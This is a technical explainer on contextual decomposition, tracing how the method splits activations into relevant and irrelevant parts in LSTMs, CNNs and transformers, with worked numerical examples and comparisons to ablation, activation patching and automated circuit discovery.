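# Contextual decomposition, from LSTMs to circuit discovery in transformers

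## Background: LSTMs, transformers, attribution and circuits

Contextual decomposition (CD) is a method for explaining what a trained neural network computed on one input. The network computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then a score for each possible answer. CD splits an activation into a relevant part, β, which estimates how much came from a source the user picks, and an irrelevant part, γ, which holds the rest. In the original version, the source is a word or phrase. Later versions also allow an image patch or one of the network's own components.

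Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced contextual decomposition (CD) in *Beyond Word Importance*. One of their examples is "used to be my favorite", a fragment of a review from a restaurant site. The fragment is a complaint, but "favorite" is strongly positive on its own, with a weight in the 93rd percentile in a simple linear model of the same kind of review. Four older scoring methods rated "favorite" as neutral or very negative in this fragment. CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, which is roughly how a person would explain it.

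The two parts always sum exactly to the activation, but that does not make the split correct. "Used to be" and "favorite" affect the review's score jointly as well as separately, so CD needs a rule for assigning the joint effect to β or γ. The rule is a convention, and the versions of CD differ mostly in which rule they use.

### LSTMs

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a sentence one word at a time. Each word enters as a vector $x_t$, a list of numbers that represents the word (300 numbers in the movie-review model of Murdoch and colleagues). The network also carries two vectors from step to step. The cell state $c_t$ is its longer-lasting memory. The hidden state $h_t$, a filtered copy of the cell state, feeds into the next step and, after the last word, into the output layer.

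Gates control what enters and leaves the memory. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector entry by entry, an operation written ⊙. The forget gate $f_t$ scales the old memory, the input gate $i_t$ scales a vector of candidate new content $g_t$, and the output gate $o_t$ scales what passes into the hidden state:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

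The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. If one entry of the memory is 0.8, and the next word produces a forget gate of 0.5, an input gate of 0.9 and a candidate of −0.6, the entry becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (−0.6) = −0.14, so a single word has changed its sign. With an output gate of 0.7, the corresponding entry of the hidden state is 0.7 × tanh(−0.14), or about −0.10.

All the gates have the same form. The forget gate, for instance, is

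$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

where $W_f$ and $V_f$ are learned matrices, $b_f$ is a learned constant (the bias), and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. The candidate $g_t$ has its own weights, with tanh in place of σ. So each of these vectors depends on the current word and, through $h_{t-1}$, on all the words before it.

This is what makes an LSTM hard to take apart. The product $i_t \odot g_t$ multiplies two quantities that each mix the new word with the old context. Suppose, in the example above, that 0.5 of the input gate's 0.9 came from the phrase of interest and 0.4 from the context, and that the candidate's −0.6 divides into −0.2 and −0.4 in the same way. Multiplying out gives −0.10 from the phrase alone, −0.16 from the context alone, and −0.28 from products of one factor from each. Those mixed products are the cross-terms.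 Here they make up more than half of the total, and arithmetic alone does not settle who should get the credit for them. (Dividing a gate's value in this way already takes a rule, since σ and tanh are not linear.)

After the last word, the output layer multiplies the hidden state by a weight matrix to get one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum to get probabilities. A language model, which predicts the next word, has the same kind of output layer, with one logit for each word in its vocabulary.

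### Transformers

Transformers, which process all the positions in a text in parallel, have replaced LSTMs in most language work. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token starts out as an embedding vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a running sum, called the residual stream, of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each block of the network consists of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both take their input from the stream and add their output back to it.

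A method that divides activations by source can handle a sum easily because the terms are already separate, but dividing activations inside the layers is harder.

An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work independently and move information from one position to another. A head turns the vector at each position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, usually by three learned linear maps. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all the positions it may draw on, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

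$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j} v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. If a query's scaled dot products with two keys are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is mostly the first value. In GPT-style language models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. BERT, a model for classifying and analysing text, also lets each position attend to later ones.

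Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as stacking its heads' outputs and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals giving each head its own matrix and summing the results, so each head adds separately to the residual stream. A source can influence a head by changing the values, which carry the content, or the queries and keys, which set the weights. Because the weights multiply the values, attention produces a different form of the LSTM's cross-terms.

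The MLP processes each position's vector separately. It maps the vector to a longer one, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and maps the result back to the original length. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations, arguing that, up to a variable scaling, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The variable scaling matters for decomposition because the divisor depends on the whole vector, so a large contribution from one head shrinks the scaled contributions of the others.

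### Attribution to inputs

Attribution means scoring each part of an input by its effect on the output. Methods that predate CD mostly score single features, such as words or pixels. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to a small change in a word's vector. Occlusion, also called leave-one-out for text, replaces a word with a neutral value such as zero and measures how far the output score falls.

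One number per word cannot show how words combine. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, give the example "not very good", in which "very" strengthens "good" and "not" then reverses the result. To take a shorter phrase, a sentiment model might score an empty review at 0, "good" at +2, "not" at −0.5, and "not good" at −3. The separate word scores add up to +1.5, so the interaction between the words is −3 − 1.5 = −4.5.

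A method that reports only two numbers, one for each word, has to include the −4.5 interaction in them. Splitting it evenly gives "good" a score of 2 − 2.25 = −0.25, and a reader would conclude that the model treats "good" as a slightly negative word. Leave-one-out does worse because it counts the interaction twice. Removing "good" moves the score from −3 to −0.5, an effect of −2.5, and removing "not" moves it from −3 to +2, an effect of −5. The two effects sum to −7.5, but the actual score is −3. Something similar happened to "favorite" in the review.

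The remedy is to score groups of words as well as single words. Murdoch and colleagues measure the interaction in a phrase by subtracting the scores of its parts from the score of the whole phrase, as in the sum above. Leave-one-out can also score a group, by removing all its words at once, but that score includes the group's interactions with the rest of the sentence. CD is designed to exclude most of those interactions.

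### Circuits and interventions

Input attribution relates a network's answer to the words in its input, while work on circuits studies how the parts inside the network produce that answer. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) represents a transformer as a graph. The nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and the edges are the routes by which one component's output enters another. A circuit is a subgraph thought to be responsible for the model's behaviour on some task.

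Two tasks recur in this literature, both on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In the greater-than task, the model gets a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. In indirect object identification (IOI), it should complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers had already traced circuits for both tasks by hand, and these circuits serve as an imperfect reference standard.

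To find out what a circuit does by itself, one has to switch off the rest of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri et al., 2024) defines a circuit's output as the model's output after every component outside the circuit is ablated. Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, and the choice of value affects the result. Zero ablation uses zeros, while mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

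The reference set then determines what the ablation removes. For IOI, the average is taken over sentences of the same form with random names, so it keeps what the head contributes to every such sentence and removes the information about which name should come next. Researchers still ablate single connections this way. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), for example, traces circuits in a two-layer transformer by replacing the vector on one edge at a time with its batch average and measuring how far the predictions shift.

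Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another actual input. In the walkthrough by Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite one component's activation with the saved one, and check whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for every component of interest. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test finds components that process the landmark but not those that detect that the sentence is in English. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead test for components that detect the language.

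Redundancy can make ablation results misleading. If either of two heads can do a job, ablating one may change very little. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over part of the main heads' work when those are ablated. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't normally use the component.

Three refinements of patching serve as competing methods or benchmarks for CD. One of these, path patching, lets a patch affect only one chosen downstream component, which separates direct influence from influence through intermediaries. According to Hsu and colleagues, it requires two model runs for each source tested.

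Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works backwards from the output towards the input. It patches one edge at a time and permanently deletes the edge if the prediction changes by less than a set threshold. On the greater-than task it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching an edge by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the task score. Estimating the effects for all edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. The estimates matched the true effects of patching poorly on the one task where the team compared them (R² = 0.27), but averaged over three tasks, EAP recovered the circuits researchers had found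 by hand better than ACDC did.

Unlike all of these methods, CD leaves the network's activations unchanged and tracks where they came from. Whether its attributions agree with what an intervention would show is an empirical question, and much of the evidence on CD for transformers concerns it.

### The line of descent

- 2018: Murdoch and colleagues publish CD for LSTM sentiment classifiers.
- 2019: Singh and colleagues present agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) at the machine-learning conference ICLR, after a preprint in 2018. It extends the scores to image networks and uses them to build a hierarchy of feature groups for one prediction.
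- September 2019: Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, propose generalized contextual decomposition (GCD) for LSTM language models. The user chooses which interactions count as relevant.
- July 2024: Hsu and colleagues release contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T), in which the source can be an attention head, and search for a circuit in a BERT model that classifies pathology reports.
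- 2025: The ICLR version of CD-T changes the attention rules and turns to the standard circuit tasks, including greater-than and IOI.
- 2026: Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, adapt CD-T to ordinary text, where no matched set of altered prompts exists, with new reference averages and a relevance score that has a sign.

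## How the original method splits the state of an LSTM

To score a phrase, Murdoch and colleagues run the LSTM over the sentence as usual and keep two running accounts of its state. If the phrase occupies positions $q$ to $r$, then at every step $t$

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

β is meant to hold what the phrase contributed by itself, and γ every contribution that involves a word outside it, even in part. All four vectors start at zero because the network's own state does. What remains is a rule for carrying the split from one step to the next.

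Splitting the linear terms requires no choice. A matrix multiplies each part separately, so $V h_{t-1} = V\beta_{t-1} + V\gamma_{t-1}$ exactly. The current word's term, $W x_t$, goes with the phrase if the word is in the phrase and with the rest if it isn't. But an LSTM also applies σ and tanh to sums and multiplies gates by other vectors, and dividing those results between the phrase and the rest does require a choice.

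### Sharing out an activation function

Suppose a tanh receives 1 from the phrase and −0.5 from elsewhere. Its output is tanh(0.5) = 0.462. Passed through tanh separately, the two inputs give 0.762 and −0.462, which add up to only 0.300. Linearisation means finding a contribution for each input, $L(y_1)$ and $L(y_2)$, so that the two add up to the output.

One way is to add the terms one at a time and credit each with the change it makes. If the 1 goes in first, it gets 0.762 and the −0.5 gets 0.462 − 0.762 = −0.300. If the −0.5 goes in first, it gets −0.462 and the 1 gets 0.924. The total is right either way, since the intermediate values cancel, but the shares depend on the order. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, used a single order in a precursor to CD that scored individual words, where the terms had a natural sequence. A phrase's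 past contribution, the context's past contribution and the current word have no such sequence. So CD averages over all the orders:

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

Here the average is ½(0.762 + 0.924) = 0.843 for the 1 and ½(−0.462 − 0.300) = −0.381 for the −0.5. They sum to 0.462. With $N$ terms there are $N!$ orders to average over, but $N$ is never more than four, so this takes little computation.

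The average is a Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Each player gets the average change in the payoff when they join, over all the orders in which the players could arrive. Here the players are the terms of the sum and the payoff is the activation. The match is exact for a single activation function when absent terms count as zero, but not for the whole network, and Murdoch and colleagues claim only an approximation to Shapley values.

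The two-term formula can also be read as giving each term its effect alone plus half of the interaction between the inputs. The interaction is what the inputs produce together minus the sum of what they produce separately, which is 0.462 − 0.300 = 0.163 (calculated before rounding). Half of that is 0.081, and 0.762 + 0.081 = 0.843. As Jumelet and colleagues point out, "linearisation" is a slightly misleading name for this because $L$ is still a nonlinear function, so doubling an input does not double its share.

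Two later write-ups misprint the formula. Murdoch (2019), in *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, and Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, both subtract the activation of $y_1$ at the end instead of that of $y_2$. As printed, the formula always gives each input of a tanh exactly half of the output, which is 0.231 each in the example. These values still sum to 0.462, so checking the sum would not reveal the mistake.

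Gates also have a bias, and Murdoch and colleagues report better results when they average only over orders in which the bias comes first. Write $P$ for everything the phrase feeds into a gate, $R$ for everything the rest of the sentence feeds into it, $b$ for the bias, and φ for whichever of σ and tanh applies. The three shares are then

$$\varphi^b = \varphi(b)$$

$$\varphi^P = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\varphi(b+P) - \varphi(b)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\varphi(b+P+R) - \varphi(b+R)\big]$$

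$$\varphi^R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\varphi(b+R) - \varphi(b)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\varphi(b+P+R) - \varphi(b+P)\big]$$

and they add up to $\varphi(b+P+R)$. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, write the phrase's share in this form.

Putting the bias first also determines how the formulas handle the sigmoid's value at zero. Since σ(0) is 0.5, a gate with no input is half open, and differences from σ(0) add up to the gate's value minus 0.5. The formulas assign the remaining 0.5 to the bias. Jumelet and colleagues object that always putting the bias first inflates its share, because that share no longer depends on how large the other terms are.

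One further choice is easy to miss. The main derivation of Murdoch and colleagues linearises the current word and the phrase's earlier contribution as separate terms. Jumelet and colleagues, and Saphra and Lopez, add them together first, as $P$ does here. The results differ. If the word, the phrase's past and the context feed 1, 1 and −1 into a tanh, the phrase gets 1.34 in total under the separate treatment and 1.24 under the merged one. (Both are larger than 1, which tanh itself can never reach. A relevant part need not be a value that the activation could take.)

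### Expanding the cell update

Once every gate is a sum of three shares, the cell update $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$ becomes a product of sums, and ordinary multiplication does the rest. At each step, sort the current word first. For each gate $k$, if $x_t$ is in the phrase,

$$P_k = W_k x_t + V_k \beta_{t-1}, \qquad R_k = V_k \gamma_{t-1}$$

and if it is outside,

$$P_k = V_k \beta_{t-1}, \qquad R_k = V_k \gamma_{t-1} + W_k x_t$$

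Then compute the shares of $f_t$, $i_t$ and $g_t$ and multiply out. The forget product has 3 × 2 = 6 terms and the input product 3 × 3 = 9, which makes 15. Murdoch and colleagues keep a term in β if both of its factors come from the phrase, or if one does and the other is a bias. Five terms qualify:

$$\beta^c_t = (f^P + f^b) \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i^P \odot g^P + i^P \odot g^b + i^b \odot g^P$$

The other ten go to γ. They comprise every product with a factor from outside the phrase, plus the product of the two biases:

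$$\gamma^c_t = f^R \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + f_t \odot \gamma^c_{t-1} + i^R \odot g_t + (i^P + i^b) \odot g^R + i^b \odot g^b$$

Deriving the recursion this way is safer than copying it. The appendix of Murdoch and colleagues gives a single formula for both cases, with conditions that switch terms on and off, some of which are misprinted. One term that should apply only outside the phrase has the condition "t > q, t < r", which describes positions inside it. Murdoch's thesis repeats this condition and adds other errors, such as the wrong weight matrix for the current word in the forget gate. Checking the sum of the two parts would catch at least the misprinted condition, because it puts the term in both parts at some steps and in neither at others.

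A full update with single numbers in place of vectors shows how the pieces fit. Let the old memory be 0.2, made up of 0.4 from the phrase and −0.2 from the rest, and let the gates receive these inputs:

| | Phrase input | Outside input | Bias | Value | Phrase share | Outside share | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate $f$ | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.104 | −0.213 | 0.731 |
| Input gate $i$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.818 | 0.213 | 0.104 | 0.500 |
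| Candidate $g$ | 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.604 | 0.766 | −0.359 | 0.197 |

The ordinary LSTM computes 0.622 × 0.2 + 0.818 × 0.604 = 0.619. CD reaches the same number through the cross-terms:

| Product | Value | Goes to |
|---|---|---|
| $f^P \times$ phrase memory | 0.042 | β |
| $f^b \times$ phrase memory | 0.292 | β |
| $i^P \times g^P$ | 0.163 | β |
| $i^P \times g^b$ | 0.042 | β |
| $i^b \times g^P$ | 0.383 | β |
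| $f^R \times$ phrase memory | −0.085 | γ |
| $f \times$ outside memory (three terms) | −0.124 | γ |
| $i^R \times g$ (three terms) | 0.063 | γ |
| $i^P \times g^R$ | −0.076 | γ |
| $i^b \times g^R$ | −0.179 | γ |
| $i^b \times g^b$ | 0.099 | γ |

The new memory of 0.619 therefore divides into $\beta^c$ = 0.922 and $\gamma^c$ = −0.304 (rounding accounts for the gaps in the last digit).

The largest entry is $i^b \times g^P$. Although the input gate's bias is zero, $i^b$ is 0.5 because a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero. The rule therefore credits the phrase with half of $g^P$. That seems reasonable, since the product involves no word outside the phrase, but it is a choice, and in this example the product makes up over 40% of the phrase's share of the memory.

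The hidden state needs one more linearisation. Murdoch and colleagues share out $\tanh(c_t)$ between $\beta^c_t$ and $\gamma^c_t$ and multiply both shares by the whole output gate:

$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L(\beta^c_t), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L(\gamma^c_t)$$

In the example, tanh(0.619) = 0.550, which splits into 0.786 from the phrase and −0.236 from the rest. Multiplying by the output gate of 0.6 gives a hidden state of 0.330, with 0.472 from the phrase and −0.142 from the rest.

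The recursion continues past the end of the phrase to the last word, with each later word assigned to the γ side. The forget gate can then move the phrase's content from $\beta^c$ to γ even while the LSTM keeps it in memory. If the forget gate has zero bias and a later word raises it to 0.95, the LSTM keeps 95% of what the phrase wrote. The bias contributes 0.5 of the gate's value and the later word contributes 0.45, so $\beta^c$ keeps only 50% and the other 45% moves to γ. After ten such steps, the memory still contains 60% of the phrase's original content, but $\beta^c$ contains only about 0.1% of it, not counting anything the phrase has added since by acting on the gates. A larger forget bias makes the loss much slower (at a bias of 2, $\beta^c$ would keep 88% per step).

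If the later word lowers the gate to 0.05 instead, the LSTM forgets nearly all of the phrase. $\beta^c$ still keeps half, and γ receives a negative entry that cancels most of that half. This may be part of why CD can mark the opening of a review as positive after a later "but" has turned the prediction negative. The score describes what the phrase put into the memory better than what the model still had at the end.

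Jumelet and colleagues object to the first of these effects. When a verb is far from its subject, its correct form depends only on the subject, but the words in between determine when the model should produce it. The original rule assigns products of the subject with those words to γ, so it discards information that the subject supplied. Their generalised version therefore changes the rule.

### Scores for phrases and for interactions

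After the last word, at step $T$, the logits are $W\beta_T + W\gamma_T$, where $W$ is the output layer's weight matrix. The phrase's score is $W\beta_T$, which has one entry per class. Murdoch and colleagues read each entry like a coefficient in a logistic regression, as the amount the phrase adds to that class's logit. For sentiment, with two classes, they subtract one entry from the other to get a single number. If the worked example were the last step and the output weight were 2, the logit would be 0.66, with 0.94 from the phrase and −0.28 from everything else.

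Each phrase requires its own pass through the sentence, since changing the phrase changes what counts as outside.

To score an interaction, Murdoch and colleagues subtract the scores of the parts from the score of the whole. If "not" scores −0.4 in a review, "bad" scores −1.5 and "not bad" scores +0.9, the interaction scores 0.9 − (−0.4) − (−1.5) = 2.8. This calculation takes three passes, one for each source. They applied the same subtraction to negations such as "isn't a bad film", and the scores mostly separated negations that made a phrase positive from those that made it negative.

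The recursion shows where the 2.8 would come from. When the LSTM reads "bad", its state already contains information from "not", so the cell update includes products with one factor from each word, such as an input-gate share due to "not" times a candidate share due to "bad". If the source is "not bad", both factors come from the phrase and the product goes to β. If the source is either word alone, the other word counts as outside the source and the product goes to γ, so the subtraction does not remove it.

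It also gives a reason to keep the bias-times-bias product out of β. That product does not depend on either word. If the rule credited it to every source, it would count once in the pair's score and twice in the scores subtracted from it, producing a spurious interaction.

CD's interaction scores mainly pick up words whose contributions are multiplied together, and they can miss words that interact by saturating the same unit. If the inputs of 1 and −0.5 in the earlier tanh example come from the only two words in a sentence, the pair scores 0.462, and the individual words score 0.843 and −0.381. The interaction score, which is the pair's score minus the sum of the words' scores, is zero, although the inputs interact by 0.163. Averaging over orders has already divided that interaction between the words. The cancellation is only partial when other terms feed the same activation.

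Saphra and Lopez turn the subtraction into a measure for any two groups of words, $A$ and $B$, by applying it to the relevant parts of the hidden state and dividing by the size of the joint part:

$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert \beta_{A \cup B} - (\beta_A + \beta_B) \rVert}{\lVert \beta_{A \cup B} \rVert}$$

They call this decompositional interdependence. It is zero if the two contributions simply add. In their LSTM language model it tended to fall as words got further apart in a sentence's grammatical structure.

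### Does β come solely from the phrase?

β still depends on input from outside the phrase, although Murdoch and colleagues describe it as the contribution made "solely" by the phrase. Their description is accurate in one sense, since β excludes every product with an outside factor. But the phrase shares being multiplied each contain φ(b + P + R) and φ(b + R), where $R$ is the outside input. In the tanh example, changing the outside input from −0.5 to +0.5 would lower the phrase's share from 0.843 to 0.602, even though the phrase's own input stays at 1.

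If the outside inputs and outside memory in the cell update are set to zero and the phrase's own inputs and memory are left unchanged, $\beta^c$ falls from 0.922 to 0.838. The context therefore accounts for 0.085 of $\beta^c$, which is supposed to exclude it. This contribution comes from the halves of interactions that the linearisation assigns to the phrase.

The output gate also lets words outside the phrase affect β, in a cruder way. It depends on the current word and the entire hidden state, and it multiplies β without dividing credit between the phrase and the other words. In the example, β was 0.472 with the gate at 0.6. If an outside word had lowered the gate to 0.1, β would have been 0.079, even though the phrase's contribution to the memory was the same. At the end of a sentence, the last word helps set this gate in every unit, so it rescales the score of every phrase before it.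 Murdoch and colleagues could have split the output gate like the forget gate, but they left it whole because splitting it didn't improve their results. Jumelet and colleagues do split it.

Jin and colleagues formally require that a phrase's score stay the same when the words around it change. They note that CD fails this requirement because γ appears in the formula for β, and they instead average over many sampled contexts. The dependence on context is defensible for a phrase's own score, since CD explains a single prediction and a phrase may affect the prediction differently in different sentences. It is harder to defend for the interaction scores, which were the reason for scoring phrases in the first place. If the score of "bad" already depends on the "not" before it, subtracting that score does not remove the effect of "bad" alone.

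None of this disturbs the sum, which would come out right under many other rules too. For the memory of 0.619, a split into 5 and −4.381 adds up just as well. What one would like to know is whether β equals the effect of the phrase, and that depends on which effect one means. There are at least three candidates in the worked example:

- Adding the phrase when only the biases are present raises the new memory by 0.838.
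- Removing the phrase from its actual context lowers the memory from 0.619 to −0.281, an effect of 0.900.
- The average of those two is 0.869, which is the Shapley value for the whole update if the phrase and the context are the two players.

CD's figure of 0.922 matches none of them and lies outside the range between the first two. The method computes Shapley values inside each gate but then assigns every product with an outside factor to γ, whereas a Shapley division of the whole update would share those products too. The gap is modest here, but we can't tell from the algebra how large it gets after forty words in a trained model.

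Saphra and Lopez, who call the decomposition "only an approximation", distinguish most clearly between two kinds of error. The first is the numerical discrepancy between the activation and the sum of its parts, which in their models was below 10⁻⁵ of the size of the logits. The second is error in allocating credit between the chosen words and their interactions with the rest, which the numerical discrepancy does not measure. For example, they note that altering the words outside the phrase might change the relevant part.

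## How later versions changed the rules for other networks

Murdoch and colleagues wrote rules for the operations inside an LSTM: matrix multiplications, sigmoids, tanhs and products with gates. Image classifiers and transformers contain other operations, so CD needed more rules to work on them. Some researchers who extended CD also disagreed with how the original rules assigned credit, and changed them.

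### ACD's rules for image networks

Singh and colleagues restated CD as a chain of layers. Each type of layer has its own rule, which takes the incoming pair (β, γ) and returns an outgoing pair. The outgoing parts only have to sum to the layer's ordinary output. Applying the rules in order splits the logits and takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. Extending CD to a new kind of network only requires writing rules for the missing layer types, and CD-T later extended the method this way.

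They focused mainly on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common type of image classifier. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum plus a bias at each position. A ReLU usually follows, and max-pooling layers shrink the result by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Singh and colleagues first applied the LSTM rules almost unchanged, much as Godin and colleagues did independently in 2018. The rules worked poorly on deep CNNs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so Singh's group changed how CD handles the bias and the ReLU.

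The LSTM rules keep the bias as a third share and settle where it belongs only when gates multiply. A plain CNN has no gates, so the bias has to go somewhere at once. Singh and colleagues divide it in proportion to the sizes of the two incoming contributions:

$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b, \qquad \gamma' = W\gamma + \frac{|W\gamma|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b$$

If $W\beta$ = 3, $W\gamma$ = −1 and $b$ = 2, the source gets three quarters of the bias, so β′ = 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and γ′ = −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. They sum to 4, the layer's actual output. A source that contributes nothing to a unit gets none of that unit's bias. Singh and colleagues found that the change made their heat maps less noisy.

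Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) adopt this rule in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, which became the ICLR version of CD-T. They say it stops the bias from affecting the relative magnitudes of β and γ. This is true when $W\beta$ and $W\gamma$ have the same sign. In the example they have opposite signs, and adding the bias changes the ratio of their sizes from 3:1 to 9:1.

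Opposite signs cause a second problem, this time for interaction scores. Suppose three features contribute 3, 1 and −2 to the unit, again with a bias of 2. The first feature alone scores 4.5, as before. The second contributes 1 and the others contribute 1 between them, so it takes half the bias and scores 2. The first two together contribute 4 against −2, take two thirds of the bias and score 5.33. The pair's score minus the separate scores is 5.33 − 6.5 = −1.17. But this layer only adds numbers up, so nothing in it interacts. The −1.17 comes entirely from the rule for sharing the bias. (If all the contributions had the same sign, the shares would add up and the artefact would vanish.)

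Max-pooling selects the unit with the largest activation, β + γ, as usual, and CD keeps that unit's β and γ. If one unit has β = 2 and γ = −1 (total 1) and its neighbour has β = 0.5 and γ = 2 (total 2.5), the neighbour is selected, and the source's contribution after pooling is 0.5. If γ were zero in both units, the first would be selected and the contribution would be 2.

### Two rules for the ReLU

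For the ReLU, Singh and colleagues dropped the average over orders. They pass β through by itself and let γ take the remainder:

$$\beta' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$$

In the July 2024 version of CD-T, Hsu and colleagues instead quote the averaged rule:

$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\gamma)\big]$$

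with β and γ swapped in the formula for γ′. Some values show where the rules part ways:

| β in | γ in | ReLU output | β′, ACD | γ′, ACD | β′, averaged | γ′, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −5 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| −3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 | 3.5 |

The two rules agree when both inputs are positive. In the third row, the rest of the image switches the unit off, but ACD passes the source's full 3 to the next layer and sets γ to −3 to cancel it. In the last row, the source lowers the unit's output from 5 to 2. ACD attributes none of this drop to the source, while the averaged rule attributes half of it.

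ACD's rule uses a single order in which the source always comes first. A ReLU's β′ then doesn't depend on γ, and β comes close to what the network would compute from the source alone. However, β gets only part of each bias, and the max-pooling selects units based on the whole image. Singh and colleagues compare CD with this kind of "build-up" test, in which they set everything outside a patch of the image to a reference value. The two look similar in early layers and diverge in later ones.

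This may be why the new rule worked better on deep networks. With the averaged rule, scores became unrealistically large in parts of the image that should not have mattered, and the new rule stopped this. If β behaves like a forward pass on a partial image, it should stay roughly within the range of ordinary activations. Neither change had much effect on the smaller networks that Singh and colleagues trained on film reviews and handwritten digits.

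ACD's new rule also helps with interactions. Suppose an input has only two features, as in the earlier tanh example, and they contribute 1 and −0.5 to a ReLU. Both rules give the pair a score of 0.5. The averaged rule gives the separate features scores of 0.75 and −0.25, so their interaction is zero. ACD's rule gives them scores of 1 and 0, so their interaction is −0.5. Running the ReLU on each contribution alone and on both together gives the same interaction.

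It is not entirely clear from the papers which of these rules applies to transformers. In July 2024, Hsu and colleagues cited Singh and colleagues but quoted the rule that Singh and colleagues had abandoned. The ICLR version refers readers to both earlier papers for the rules it does not restate, but those papers disagree. Its general principle is that β should hold the terms that depend solely on the incoming β, which fits ACD's ReLU rule and excludes the averaged one.

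### Building a hierarchy of phrases

A 20-word sentence contains 210 phrases, counting single words and the whole sentence, and a reader won't look at 210 scores. The second half of Singh and colleagues' paper describes a search that picks out a few of them.

1. Score every word alone and put the words in a queue, highest score first.
2. Take the top groups off the queue and add them to the hierarchy.
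3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word, on either side, to make new candidates.
4. Give each candidate a priority equal to its own CD score minus the score of the group it grew from, and put it in the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the hierarchy covers the sentence.

A setting $k$, which is 90 for text and 95 for images, determines how many groups count as "top". Singh and colleagues define it inconsistently. In the prose, it selects groups within $k$% of the highest score, but in the pseudocode it is a percentile. For a short phrase this hardly matters, because only one group at a time qualifies under the percentile reading.

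In the paper's example, "not very good", suppose the scores for the positive class are −0.5 for "not", 0.2 for "very", 2 for "good", 3 for "very good" and −2.5 for the whole phrase. "Good" goes into the hierarchy first. Its only neighbour is "very", so "very good" enters the queue with a priority of 3 − 2 = 1. That is higher than the priority of either remaining single word, so "very good" goes in next. Adding "not" gives the full phrase a priority of −2.5 − 3 = −5.5.

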